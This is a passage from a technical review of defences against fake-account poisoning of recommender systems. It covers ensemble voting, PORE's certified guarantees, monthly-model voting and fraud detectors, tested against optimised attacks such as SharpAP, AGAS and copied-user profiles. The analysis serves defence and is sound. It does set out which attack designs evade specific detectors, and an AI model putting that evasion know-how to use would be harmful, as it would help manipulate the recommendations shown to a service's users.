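| RMF | 21.2% | 19.9% | 6.4% | 16.6% | 2.7% |
| Fine-tuning on neighbours | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 56.4% |

Fine-tuning nearly stopped four of these attacks, but MixInf still put its targets in more than half of all lists. RMF was the most consistent, which shows that a robust objective can help even with unpopular films. APR did much better here than adversarial training in the tests by Wang, Lian and colleagues, who kept the disturbances small to limit the loss of accuracy.

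Four of the five results for least trimmed squares are almost exact multiples of 20 per cent. Each attack had five targets, so trimming would produce this pattern if it fully protected some films and failed completely on others. The film example is also all-or-nothing, because trimming removes either the fake ratings or the genuine ones.

Xu and colleagues compared accuracy on attacked data with and without fine-tuning. For matrix factorisation on MovieLens 1M, fine-tuning raised accuracy under all seven attacks they tried. For a related model, NSVD, it lowered accuracy under six of the seven, by up to 19 per cent. These comparisons do not show how fine-tuning affects accuracy when there is no attack.

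Fine-tuning also slows the system down. On data from the review site Yelp, matrix factorisation took 0.056 seconds per user instead of 0.007. The operator must also choose k, and the best value varied greatly. For matrix factorisation, Xu and colleagues used 12 neighbours on MovieLens but 650 on FilmTrust, which has only 796 users. A group that large includes most of the service's users and probably most of the fake accounts.

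## Bagging and voting over subsamples of users

An operator can also keep every rating at full weight and train many models. Bagging (short for bootstrap aggregating) trains each model on a different random sample of the data and combines their predictions by vote. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced it in 1996 to make predictions more accurate. It can also defend against poisoned ratings if fake accounts are missing from enough of the samples, so sample size matters most.

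### First tests on spam and intrusion detection

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011) argued in *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks* that poisoned training examples are a kind of outlier. Earlier research had found that bagging reduces the influence of outliers, especially if the most outlying examples are less likely to enter each sample. This weighted sampling resembles damping through the loss function, except that a suspicious example enters fewer samples instead of counting for less in a single model.

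Biggio's group trained each classifier in an ensemble on its own random sample. They tested this on a widely used spam filter and on a system that detects attacks on websites. They described the results as preliminary and called bagging "a very promising defence strategy".

Both systems are classifiers, so the results may not carry over to recommenders. Votes on an e-mail are split between only two answers, whereas votes on a recommendation can be spread over thousands of items. Average-pattern accounts are also not outliers, so weighted bagging might sample them more often than a genuine customer with unusual taste.

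### How large a sample can be

A standard bootstrap sample has as many entries as the full data set. Because it draws with replacement, it contains some accounts several times and others not at all. With n accounts, the chance that it includes any particular one is

1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 0.63

A single fake account is missing from about 37 per cent of the samples, so the vote can reduce its influence. But if 60 of 6,100 accounts are fake, the average sample contains about 38 of them, and the chance that it contains none is less than one in 10²⁶. Every model then learns from roughly the same share of fake ratings as a single model trained on all the data, so the vote would probably produce much the same recommendations as that model.

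Smaller samples change this. If a share f of all accounts is fake, a sample of s users is clean with probability

(1 − f)ˢ

The table applies this formula to a service the size of MovieLens 1M, with 6,040 genuine users. It also shows the average number of ratings per film in each sample.

| Users in sample | Ratings per film | Clean samples, 10 fakes | Clean samples, 60 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 92% | 61% |
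| 200 | 8 | 72% | 14% |
| 500 | 21 | 44% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 42 | 19% | 0.005% |
| Full size | 254 | 0.005% | Practically none |

With 60 fake accounts in the data, most samples will be free of fakes only if each contains no more than 70 users. A model trained on 70 users has very little data on most films. A fake account also has more influence in the small samples that include it, because one fake among 50 users is an attack size of about 2 per cent.

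Weighted bagging would allow larger samples if fake accounts were given lower weights. If each of the 60 fakes had a tenth of the usual chance of being in a sample, 82 per cent of samples of 200 users would contain no fakes, instead of 14 per cent. However, the operator would again have to recognise fake accounts, which plain bagging does not require.

### A guarantee for classifiers

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved how many poisoned examples a bagged classifier can withstand. Let p₁ be the probability that a model trained on a random sample of k examples predicts the leading label, and p₂ the probability that it predicts the runner-up. If an attacker adds e examples to n genuine ones, the ensemble's prediction cannot change as long as

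(1 + e/n)ᵏ < 1 + p₁ − p₂

For example, suppose each model trains on a sample of 100 images from a set of 60,000. If 95 per cent of the models predict one label and 5 per cent another, adding up to 386 images to the training set cannot change the prediction. The guarantee holds for any learning algorithm and any choice of poisoned examples. Jia, Cao and Gong also proved that guaranteeing a larger number requires assumptions about the algorithm.

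They tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 1,000 models each trained on a sample of 100 images. The ensemble correctly classified 91.1 per cent of the test images with a guarantee that no attacker could change the result by altering, deleting or adding 100 training examples. Three earlier methods with guarantees scored zero against the same number of poisoned examples, even on an easier version of the task. But 100 examples are only 0.17 per cent of the training data, so about 85 per cent of the samples would contain none of them. The task also suits small samples, because a model can learn a good deal about ten digits from 100 images.

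### How PORE combines the votes

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, extended this kind of guarantee to recommenders. PORE can use any existing recommendation algorithm to train its base recommenders, which are the models that vote. It works as follows:

1. Pick s different users at random and train a base recommender on their ratings alone.
2. Use it to recommend N′ items to each of those s users. It makes no recommendations to anyone else.
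3. Repeat this for T random samples.
4. For each user, count how many base recommenders chose each item.
5. Recommend the N items with the most votes.

The item probability p(i) is the share of all possible samples whose base recommender would recommend item i to the user. There are too many possible samples to train a model on each, so the T models only estimate p(i).

PORE guarantees a certified intersection size, r. If r is 6 for a user's top-10 film list and ten fake accounts, at least six of the films that would be listed without an attack will stay on the list, whatever ratings those accounts enter. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every genuine rating and every detail of the algorithm, and each fake account can rate any number of items.

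PORE calculates r from a lower bound on the probability of each item it is meant to keep and an upper bound on the probability of every other item. It calculates these bounds with the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to find confidence limits for a proportion. Jia and colleagues wanted 99.9 per cent confidence that r would be correct for all users at once. MovieLens 1M has almost 24 million pairs of users and films, so the permitted chance of error for each bound is about 4 in 100 billion.

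Such strict limits require many models. If an item gets 700 votes from 100,000 models, its lower bound is equivalent to about 540 votes. If it gets seven votes from 1,000 models, its lower bound is equivalent to about a tenth of a vote, although the proportion is the same.

### Calculating the certified intersection size

The guarantee assumes the worst about any base recommender whose sample contains a fake account, namely that the attacker controls its votes completely. The term σ measures how much this could help a competing item. With n genuine users and e fake accounts,

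σ = [s / (n + e)] · C(n + e, s) / C(n, s) − s/n

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s users from n. For n = 6,040, s = 200 and e = 10, the ratio of the two counts is 1.400, so

σ = 0.03306 × 1.400 − 0.03311 = 0.013

That is large for an item probability, which cannot exceed 0.033 because each user has only a 200 in 6,040 chance of being in a subsample. An attacker with ten accounts could therefore close a gap equal to 40 per cent of that maximum.

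An item is safe from one particular competitor if its lower bound exceeds the competitor's upper bound plus σ. However, an attacker who wants to leave fewer than r of the protected items on the list has to bring in at least N − r + 1 others. Each base recommender has only N′ votes per user, so the attacker has to divide the votes among those items. For c competing items, the threshold becomes

(sum of their upper bounds + N′ · σ) / c

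PORE takes the N − r + 1 strongest competitors and calculates this threshold for the weakest c of them, for every possible c. It also calculates the single-item threshold and uses the lowest of all these values. The certified intersection size is the largest r for which the r-th highest lower bound among the protected items exceeds that value.

Suppose there are 100,000 base recommenders with one vote each, and the system shows ten films. The user is in about 3,311 of the samples, and σ corresponds to 1,317 votes. Every film outside the list has an upper bound of 50 votes. The table shows the lower bounds of the ten listed films, in votes, and the threshold for each value of r.

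| r | Lower bound of the r-th film | Threshold | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 182 | Yes |
| 2 | 550 | 196 | Yes |
| 3 | 450 | 215 | Yes |
| 4 | 360 | 238 | Yes |
| 5 | 280 | 269 | Yes |
| 6 | 220 | 313 | No |
| 7 | 180 | 379 | No |
| 8 | 140 | 489 | No |
| 9 | 110 | 708 | No |
| 10 | 90 | 1,367 | No |

At least five of the ten films are certain to stay on the list. If PORE considered only one competitor at a time, the threshold would be 1,367 votes in every row, and PORE could not guarantee that any of the ten would stay.

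PORE doesn't have to check every row. As r rises, the lower bounds fall and the thresholds rise, so once one value fails, all higher values fail too. PORE can therefore use a binary search, which starts near the middle and discards half of the remaining values each time. Here it tries 6, which fails, and then 3, 4 and 5, which pass.

### Comparison with ordinary certified bagging

Jia and colleagues compared PORE with the 2020 guarantee for classifiers, treating each item as a label. PORE did much better on MovieLens 100K and MovieLens 1M. On MovieLens 10M, which has about ten million ratings, the older guarantee dropped to zero with a single fake account. Jia and colleagues attribute PORE's advantage to the fact that it considers several competing items together.

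The older formula suggests another reason. With one fake account and samples of s users, its condition always fails, however popular the item is. No item probability can exceed s/n, so the right-hand side is at most 1 + s/n, and the left-hand side is (1 + 1/n)ˢ, which is never smaller than that. The older guarantee allows for an attacker who controls samples that don't include the user, while PORE uses the fact that models trained on those samples have no vote. The comparison shows that the older formula is unsuitable for this design, but not that PORE's guarantees are strong.

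### Guaranteed accuracy and accuracy without an attack

PORE can also guarantee a minimum accuracy by calculating r for the user's held-out items instead of the user's normal list. Suppose r is 2, the system recommends ten films and the user has 40 held-out films. Precision is then certain to be at least 2/10 = 0.20 and recall at least 2/40 = 0.05. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is at least 0.08. Jia and colleagues average these minimums over all genuine users and call the results certified precision, certified recall and certified F1.

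On MovieLens 100K and MovieLens 1M, all three fell as the number of fake accounts grew. How quickly they fell depended on the settings:

- Larger samples gave higher guarantees against very few fakes, but those guarantees fell faster as the number of fakes grew.
- Giving each base recommender only one vote lowered the guarantees against a single fake account but made them last longer against more.
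- Shorter recommendation lists had higher precision without an attack, but their certified precision fell faster. Longer lists had higher certified recall.
- More base recommenders gave higher guarantees, because the confidence limits became tighter.

The researchers built the base recommenders with either item-item filtering or Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), which learns to rank the items a user has chosen above the rest. The two algorithms gave similar guarantees, except that BPR had higher certified precision on MovieLens 1M. PORE also produced guarantees on MovieLens 10M, with samples of 5,000 users and only 1,000 base recommenders.

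The next table shows accuracy for lists of ten recommendations when there is no attack. In each pair, the first number is for a single model trained on all the data and the second is for the ensemble.

| Data and algorithm | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K, item-item | 0.331, 0.333 | 0.176, 0.178 |
| MovieLens 100K, BPR | 0.350, 0.352 | 0.182, 0.173 |
| MovieLens 1M, item-item | 0.270, 0.263 | 0.104, 0.104 |
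| MovieLens 1M, BPR | 0.324, 0.363 | 0.118, 0.119 |

The largest loss was about 5 per cent of recall, for BPR on MovieLens 100K. On MovieLens 1M, the BPR ensemble improved precision by 12 per cent. Voting therefore seems to lose little accuracy, which is an advantage over strong smoothing or adversarial training.

However, these results come from samples of 300 users on MovieLens 100K and 1,000 on MovieLens 1M, while the guarantees used samples of 200 and 500 by default. Although Jia and colleagues report that sample size made little difference to accuracy without an attack, it greatly affects the guarantee. For a service the size of MovieLens 1M, the following table gives the share of a user's base recommenders that must choose the same film before PORE can guarantee even one film in a list of ten. It assumes that each base recommender has one vote and that films outside the protected set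 get none.

| Users in sample | 10 fakes | 60 fakes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.8% | 6% |
| 200 | 4% | 64% |
| 500 | 14% | Impossible |
| 1,000 | 51% | Impossible |

With the 1,000-user samples used in the accuracy test, bagging gives no protection against ten fake accounts unless more than half of the base recommenders agree on one film out of several thousand. Only very small samples offer a useful guarantee against 60 fake accounts, or 1 per cent of users.

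### Why a push attack can still succeed

PORE's guarantee is for untargeted attacks, but a push attack needs only one place on the list. Even if PORE guarantees nine of the ten films, the attacker's film can take the tenth place for every user.

In the example with ten fake accounts, about 28 per cent of the user's base recommenders have a fake account in their sample. If all of these voted for the attacker's film, it would get about 940 votes, while the most popular genuine film would keep about 500 from clean samples. The attacker's film would then be first on the list, but the guarantee that five of the original ten films remain would still hold.

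This is the worst case, since one fake account among 200 users may not determine what a model recommends. But it is plausible for an obscure film. One account in 200 is an attack size of 0.5 per cent, and Lam and Riedl pushed films effectively in a user-user system with 0.3 per cent.

PORE can rule out a push attack only by guaranteeing all ten films. It cannot do this against more than two fake accounts if it uses samples of 200 and one vote per base recommender. With three fake accounts, each film would need more than 350 votes, but the user has only 3,311 in total. Giving each base recommender ten votes would remove this obstacle, though the tenth film would still need votes from more than 40 per cent of the base recommenders to withstand ten fake accounts. Jia and colleagues leave a guarantee against push attacks, such as a limit on how many users would see the target, to future work.

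### Other conditions of the guarantee

The operator also has to decide in advance how many fake accounts the guarantee should cover. If an attacker opens more than that, the certified intersection size, r, may no longer hold. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that r can drop to zero when a large share of the accounts is fake. Smaller samples would help, but below some size they make the system less accurate.

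Calculating r also requires a clean rating matrix. If the matrix already contains fake ratings, r measures how well PORE can preserve a list that the attacker has already changed. The operator could calculate r from trusted ratings, which have the coverage gaps described earlier, but the result would apply to those users and items and not necessarily to the live service. The vote doesn't require clean data, so an operator can still use the ensemble without knowing how strong its guarantee is.

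The guarantee is more cautious than it needs to be in allowing each fake account to rate every item. On MovieLens 100K, that means 1,682 ratings per account, or 1.7 per cent of the total from all genuine users, and an operator could easily spot such an account. Jia and colleagues suggest that limiting the number of ratings per fake account, or using knowledge of a particular base algorithm, could lead to stronger guarantees.

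### The cost of training thousands of models

A base recommender serves only the users in its sample, so most of the models are no use to any given user. With samples of 50 from 6,040 users, each user is in 0.8 per cent of the samples. Giving everyone an average of 100 votes would take about 12,000 models, or about 3,000 with samples of 200.

The total training time is nevertheless about the same. Jia and colleagues found that it rises in proportion to both the number of models and the number of users in each sample. Training 12,000 models with 50 users each therefore takes about as long as training 3,000 models with 200 users each, or training one model on the full data 100 times. In general, adding one vote per user takes as long as one full training run.

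By this measure, the 100,000 models that Jia and colleagues trained for MovieLens 1M, each on 500 users, were equivalent to about 8,300 full training runs. An operator who wants only the protection of the vote would need far fewer, because accuracy without an attack was similar with a small number of models. The operator can also train the models in parallel but still has to store them all and combine their votes.

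The problem gets worse as the number of users grows if the share of fake accounts stays the same. With a million users, 1 per cent of them fake, most samples are clean only if they contain fewer than 70 users. Giving each user 100 votes would take about 1.4 million models. If only 60 of the million accounts were fake, samples could contain about 11,500 users, and fewer than 9,000 models would be enough. Voting is therefore most practical for large services that face only a few fake accounts.

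Many recommenders can serve people who were not in their training data, which would avoid most of this waste. An item-item model trained without Ana, for example, could still use her ratings to recommend films to her, so 100 models would give her 100 votes. The guarantee for classifiers would then be useful for her top recommendation. With samples of 50 from 6,040 users, a film that led the runner-up by 10 percentage points would be safe against 11 fake accounts. PORE does not use this option, so it is unclear how often one film would have such a lead.

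### Dividing the accounts into separate groups

Random samples overlap, so one fake account can influence many models. Some classifier ensembles avoid this by dividing the data into separate groups and training one model on each. A hash function assigns each account to a group by calculating the group number from something fixed, such as the account number. One fake account can then affect only one model. At worst, that model's vote switches from the leading answer to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two, so e fake accounts cannot change the result if the lead is more than 2e votes.

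If an operator divided 6,100 accounts, including 60 fakes, into 200 groups of about 30, the fakes would fall into about 52 groups, leaving the models trained on the other 148 clean. But because each user would belong to only one group, the method would work only if models could serve users from other groups, as item-item filtering can. Each model would also have very little data, from only about 30 users.

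Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, question whether it is best to spread poisoned data evenly. Their method gives each training example a risk score based on several signs of poisoning and uses that score to assign it to a group. The method keeps all the data, so a false alarm does not delete genuine examples. An uneven spread could help because 60 fake accounts concentrated in ten groups would corrupt ten models instead of about 52.

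Bena and colleagues tested this on two-label classifiers, against attackers who reversed some of the labels in the training data. They report that it was more robust than existing ensembles even with a moderate number of models, provided the training set was robust enough to begin with. Some ensembles with formal guarantees need more than 1,000 models. The risk scores again depend on recognising suspicious data, although a mistake does less harm than in a filter that removes accounts.

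Other work has improved the calculation of the guarantee rather than the ensemble. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) considers all of a classifier's predictions together, since an attacker has to use the same poisoned data against all of them. Certifying each prediction separately assumes that the attacker can choose the worst possible poisoned data for each one.

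In one test of ordinary bagging, 2,737 of 10,000 predictions were guaranteed to stay the same when the guarantee was calculated separately for each prediction, and 3,621 when it was calculated jointly. Both numbers fell to zero when the attacker could poison twice as much data. PORE calculates its guarantee separately for each user. A joint calculation might raise its average guarantee too, because ten fake accounts have to use the same ratings against every user.

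### Training one model for each period

Any guarantee that depends on the number of fake accounts fails if an attacker can open unlimited accounts. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, base their guarantee on the timing of the attack instead. Their method trains one model on each month's data and takes a vote among the most recent models. This works because an attacker can add any amount of data but cannot date it earlier than the start of the attack.

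Suppose 24 monthly models classify a news headline and the attack began eight months ago. The attacker may control the eight newest models, but the other 16 are clean. If 13 of the clean models vote for "travel" and three for "politics", the attacker can raise "politics" to at most 11 votes, so "travel" still wins even if the attacker has added millions of examples.

The method can also guarantee protection against attacks of limited length, whenever they took place. A six-month attack can affect six monthly models. If each model learned from the previous 12 months, a one-month attack could affect 12 models, so short training periods give better protection. Unlike PORE, the method does not need clean data to calculate its guarantee. On data that may already be poisoned, the calculation shows how long an attack would have had to last to change the result.

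Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 headlines from the news site HuffPost, published between 2012 and 2017 in 41 categories. They used the first 36 months only for training and classified the headlines from each later month with models trained on earlier data. A single model trained on only the latest month classified 54.1 per cent of headlines correctly, compared with 53.2 per cent for one trained on the latest 12 months. Accuracy fell only slightly when 24 monthly models voted. A sizeable share of the predictions was safe against attacks that had begun as much as eight to 11 months earlier, or that had lasted as long as six to nine months.

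The effect of older data varied by category. Training on 12 months instead of one reduced accuracy on world news from 59 to 26 per cent but raised it on college news from 42 to 57 per cent. A recommender might show similar differences between new releases and old favourites.

Training takes little compute because the operator trains only one new model a month and keeps the older ones. For a recommender, the operator could divide ratings by the date they were entered. Buying old accounts would then give an attacker no advantage, since new ratings from those accounts would still reach only the newest models. But an attacker who spread fake ratings over a year could still affect 12 of the 24 models.

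New items are the main difficulty. A film released three months ago has ratings in only three of the 24 monthly models, so it can get at most three votes. This limit would protect users from a push attack on a new film, but it would keep a genuinely popular new film off many lists for months. Counting only the models trained since the film's release would solve this, but an attack that began on the release date could affect all of them.

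## How the defences fare against optimised attacks

A defence that works against random or average profiles may still fail against an optimised attack, because computed ratings may not follow the patterns the defender expects. Several studies have run the same optimised attacks against different defences. Some count how many fake accounts a detector finds, while others measure how often the target item still appears in recommendation lists. Measuring recommendations is more useful to an operator, because a filter can remove most of the fake accounts and still leave enough to promote the target.

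In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021), a detector missed about 30 per cent of the fake accounts and flagged about 12 per cent of genuine users. At an attack size of 5 per cent, the remaining fakes still raised the targets' hit ratio to 0.0067, about 2.7 times its initial value. On a service with 10,000 genuine users and 500 fakes, the same error rates would leave 150 fakes and remove 1,200 genuine users. At an attack size of 0.5 per cent, the hit ratio stayed fairly low, but partly because the detector had wrongly removed many genuine users who had rated the targets. A legitimate item would also drop out of recommendations if the detector removed its genuine raters.

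### Three defences against sharpness-aware poisoning

*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, from April 2026, presents SharpAP, an addition to existing attacks that makes them more effective on recommenders other than the substitute they were computed on. Defenders therefore have less reason to expect an attack to fail because the real recommender differs from the substitute.

The researchers used data from MovieLens 1M (6,014 users), the location network Gowalla (13,149) and Amazon books (52,643). They reduced the data to yes-or-no interactions. On MovieLens, they counted only five-star ratings, which left 226,310 of about a million. Fake accounts numbered 1 per cent of genuine users, or about 60 on MovieLens, and none could interact with more items than the average user (38 on MovieLens). The attacker knew all the genuine data but not the recommender, and so used a substitute to design the attack.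 In the main tests, the substitute was a form of matrix factorisation, and the researchers then trained five recommenders on the poisoned data. They averaged the results over ten runs.

The hit ratio is the share of genuine users whose recommendation list contains at least one of five target items. For lists of 20 on MovieLens, the strongest attack raised it from 2.9 to 4.5 per cent with the ranking method BPR, and from 4.2 to 6.6 per cent with LightGCN, a recommender that updates its representation of each user and item from their neighbours in a network.

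The study reports results for three defences, all on MovieLens 1M. PCA removes accounts that add little to the main patterns in the data, APT trains on fake users of its own, and PamaCF adapts its training disturbances to each user. The clearest results come from group attacks, which promoted five popular films to the 1,705 women in the data but not to the 4,309 men. The measure for these is

D@10 = hit ratio among women − hit ratio among men

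for lists of ten. A D@10 of 0.0421 means that the share of women with a target in their list was 4.21 percentage points higher than the share of men. It does not reveal how many people saw a target, since 5 per cent against 0.79 and 30 per cent against 25.79 give the same score. D@10 was also above zero before any attack, at 0.0112 for BPR and 0.0351 for LightGCN. DADA and RAPU in the table are two of the existing attacks that the researchers combined with SharpAP.

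| Recommender and attack | No defence | PCA | APT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR, DADA | 0.0266 | 0.0253 | 0.0248 | 0.0211 |
| BPR, DADA with SharpAP | 0.0421 | 0.0322 | 0.0345 | 0.0304 |
| LightGCN, DADA | 0.0481 | 0.0440 | 0.0421 | 0.0413 |
| LightGCN, DADA with SharpAP | 0.0712 | 0.0593 | 0.0574 | 0.0558 |
| LightGCN, RAPU with SharpAP | 0.0723 | 0.0665 | 0.0582 | 0.0564 |

PCA cut the score of the strongest attack on BPR by about 24 per cent, APT by 18 and PamaCF by 28. For the same attack on LightGCN, the reductions were 17, 19 and 22 per cent respectively. RAPU with SharpAP was a slightly stronger attack on LightGCN, and PCA cut its score by only 8 per cent, compared with 20 for APT and 22 for PamaCF.

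These percentages slightly understate the defences' effect, because part of each score was there before the attack. For BPR, the attack added 0.0309 to D@10, and PamaCF removed 0.0117 of that, or 38 per cent. If the men's hit ratio did not change, the attack reached about 53 more women without the defence and about 33 more with it. On LightGCN, PamaCF removed 43 per cent of what either attack added. These shares are approximate, because the study doesn't give D@10 for defended models without an attack.

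SharpAP increased the attacks' effect by more than any defence reduced it. The researchers tested three existing attacks on both recommenders, with and without SharpAP. In all six cases, the SharpAP version scored higher against PamaCF than the original did with no defence. PamaCF did much better against the weakest of the original attacks on BPR, removing nearly three-quarters of the effect the attack had added.

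The defences were less effective against attacks on all users. The strongest such attack on BPR had a hit ratio of 0.0194 for lists of ten, which fell to 0.0187 with PCA, 0.0176 with APT and 0.0173 with PamaCF. On LightGCN, the strongest attack's hit ratio fell from 0.0261 to 0.0255 with PCA, 0.0247 with APT and 0.0223 with PamaCF.

The scattering of fake accounts among real users does not by itself explain PCA's weak results. PCA relies on fake accounts being built alike, and a plot of the accounts shows the fakes from one original attack in tight clusters and those from its SharpAP version scattered. But in the group attacks on BPR, PCA cut the score of that SharpAP version by 30 per cent and the score of the original by only 11 per cent.

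PamaCF had the lowest score in 22 of the 24 comparisons, so it is probably the best of the three on this data. The order of PCA and APT is less certain. The defence results have no error margins, and the undefended hit ratios for lists of 20 typically varied by 0.001 to 0.005 between runs.

The study also leaves out how each defence affects accuracy. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024), which introduced PamaCF, reports this. In its tests, methods that detect fake accounts misclassified some users and made recommendations worse, while PamaCF raised recall at 20 by 13.84 per cent on average over an undefended model. Wang, Lian and colleagues, however, measured a loss of accuracy for simpler adversarial training, and independent tests would be needed to resolve the difference.

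### Very small attacks and the detectors that miss them

Many detectors assume that an effective attack needs a sizeable group of accounts. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an attack with far fewer. In Amazon book data with 21,965 users, they targeted a group with similar tastes. Ten fake accounts raised the share of this group with the target item in their top 20 recommendations from zero to 1.14 per cent. The percentages reported for the group are all multiples of 0.0952, which suggests that it had 1,050 members and that the item reached about 12 of them. With five fake accounts, it reached about four.

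Mao and colleagues then tried two detectors and measured each by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake account gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The link-based detector FAP never exceeded 0.22, so it usually rated genuine users as more suspicious than fake ones. Reversing its ranking would have given an AUC of at least 0.78, but an operator without known fakes would have no reason to do so.

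The second detector scores each account by how often the items in it occur together elsewhere in the data. Mao and colleagues chose it because their attack produces unusual combinations of items. With ten fake accounts, its AUC was 0.72. If all 21,965 users were ranked from most to least suspicious, about 6,100 genuine users would rank above the average fake account.

*AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) also tested FAP, at a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of genuine users. FAP found between 0.0 and 1.2 per cent of the fake ones, about what random flagging would achieve. The attack was on generative recommenders, which produce the next item's identifier piece by piece instead of scoring every item. The result is still relevant to collaborative filtering because FAP examines the interaction data, not the recommender. In the tests by Feng and colleagues described earlier, FAP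 found 21 of 60 fake accounts, so its performance depends heavily on the attack.

### How the ranking of detectors changes with the attack

A detector can be the best against one attack and the worst against another. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compares five detectors on five data sets. The table gives the percentage of fake accounts each detector found on MovieLens 1M. PoisonRec, AgentSA and AgentAttack are earlier attacks, and AGAS is the group attack by coordinated software agents.

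| Detector | PoisonRec | AgentSA | AgentAttack | AGAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaseDetect | 92 | 90 | 89 | 33 |
| DHAGCN | 91 | 89 | 88 | 32 |
| PCA | 75 | 77 | 77 | 29 |
| GAGE | 62 | 90 | 74 | 30 |
| MD-CBA | 60 | 91 | 72 | 29 |

The detector MD-CBA came last against PoisonRec but first against AgentSA, so testing only one of these attacks would have led to the wrong choice of detector for the other. An older comparison, *RecAD* (2023), tested six detectors against five attacks. The three trained on labelled examples performed consistently across attacks, though they did not always score best. A detector trained on both labelled and unlabelled accounts failed because the test provided too little data for it.

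AGAS violates the assumption that a fake account behaves the same way throughout a campaign, and all five detectors found about a third of its accounts or fewer. However, the exact figures are hard to interpret. If precision and recall refer to the fake accounts, the PCA results imply that 54 per cent of the accounts in the AGAS test were fake, and that PCA flagged 58 per cent of the genuine users. The same calculation for PoisonRec implies that 34 per cent were fake, although all the attacks supposedly had the same number of accounts. The table is reasonable evidence that varying an account's behaviour helps an attacker, but it does not reliably show how many false alarms a service with 1 per cent fake accounts would get.

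### Strong attacks and adaptive attacks

A strong attack has a large effect on the recommender, and an adaptive attack also targets the assumption behind a particular defence. SharpAP is strong but not adaptive, because the researchers computed it on undefended recommenders and only afterwards added PCA, APT or PamaCF. If a defence fails against such an attack, an adaptive one would presumably do at least as well, but a defence that succeeds may do so only because the attacker was not trying to get past it.

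Few defences have been tested against adaptive attacks. PCA is an exception, because the average-over-popular attack of 2009 exploits its dependence on how people choose items. *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* (2022) attacked GraphRfi, a recommender with built-in fraud detection that researchers had presented as robust, and proposed a replacement. The replacement assumes that the operator can already identify some of the fake accounts reliably, and it reportedly works even when that share is only 30 per cent. FAP's results suggest that operators might not be able to identify even 30 per cent of the fake accounts in a new attack.

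Mao and colleagues adapted their attack to their own co-occurrence detector by weakening the pattern it detects. One version reduced the detector's AUC from 0.72 to 0.61, close to the 0.60 of a simpler attack. The hit ratio also fell, from 0.74 to 0.40 per cent, so the detector limited the damage even though the attacker could largely evade it. With five fake accounts, one adapted version had both a lower AUC and a higher hit ratio than the original, but this may be chance with so few accounts.

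AGAS is between the two kinds. It adapts to defences in general by reacting to signs that a service is rejecting or discounting its ratings, but nothing indicates that Nguyen, Pham and colleagues adjusted it to the five detectors in their comparison.

The most systematic test is by Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026), in *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection*. Many modern detectors do not examine an account's ratings directly but use the factors that a recommender has learned for it. Swarup and colleagues proved a simple limit on such detectors. Suppose the factors depend only on a summary of the account's history, such as which items it contains, and the summaries of fake and genuine accounts have the same distribution. Then

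P(fake account scores higher than genuine one) = 1/2

with ties split evenly. Any score computed from the same factors has the same distribution for both groups, so a more complex detector cannot help. Neither can a vote among several detectors that all use those factors.

They built an attack that nearly meets this condition, using fake accounts that are close copies of real users. On a 30 per cent sample of MovieLens 1M users, detectors based on LightGCN's factors had an AUC between 0.94 and 1.00 against conventional and computer-generated profiles, but between 0.48 and 0.51 against the copies. The detectors' estimated probabilities did not reflect this drop. They were off by 0.006 on average in the easiest test and by 0.37 in the hardest, so an operator who relied on them would have been badly misled.

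Swarup and colleagues found that a much simpler check still worked. For each account, they used Jaccard similarity to find the other account with the most similar set of items, which exposes near-duplicates. This check had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.97 in all four tests with copied accounts. Its average precision was only 0.50 to 0.57, so an operator working down the list would find roughly one genuine user for every fake. These attacks targeted the learned factors, not the similarity check, so the check has not yet been tested against an attack adapted to evade it.

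No published study appears to have tested APT, PamaCF, STOP or Trust-GRS against an adaptive attack. The comparisons also leave out ensembles. PORE's guarantee covers attackers who know every detail of the system, so adapting the attack does not weaken the guarantee within its limits. However, nobody seems to have measured how PORE's vote compares with filtering or damping when an optimised attack promotes a single item.

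### From MovieLens to a commercial service

MovieLens 1M has a few thousand films and unusually active users, and attacks on it reach far more people per fake account than attacks on larger catalogues. In the undefended tests of *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, the strongest attack on LightGCN raised the hit ratio by 2.46 percentage points on MovieLens, but by only 0.05 points on the Amazon data, which covers 91,599 books. Applied to all genuine users, these figures mean that 60 fake accounts reached about 148 additional people on MovieLens, while 526 reached about 26 on Amazon. The researchers attribute a similar difference between MovieLens and Gowalla to catalogue size.

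Item popularity also had the opposite effect from that in Lam and Riedl's experiments, where obscure films were the easiest to push. On MovieLens with BPR, DADA with SharpAP raised the hit ratio for lists of 20 from 4.7 to 8.3 per cent for popular targets and from 0.29 to 0.58 per cent for unpopular ones. The relative increase was larger for the unpopular films, but they still appeared in very few users' lists. Lam and Riedl's fake accounts rated every film, and their user-user system needed only a few ratings to make a confident prediction. A modern recommender trained on clicks may protect obscure items better because it seldom recommends them.

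Defences do not carry over reliably either. Swarup and colleagues repeated their test with copied accounts on two other data sets, using the same recipe on all three. The first number in each pair is the AUC against conventional attacks, and the second is the AUC against copies.

| Data | Items | Ratings per user | Detector on LightGCN factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 3,416 | 165 | 1.00, 0.53 |
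| Amazon Musical Instruments | 27,637 | 9 | 0.99, 0.81 |
| CiaoDVD | 2,069 | 16 | 0.88, 0.85 |

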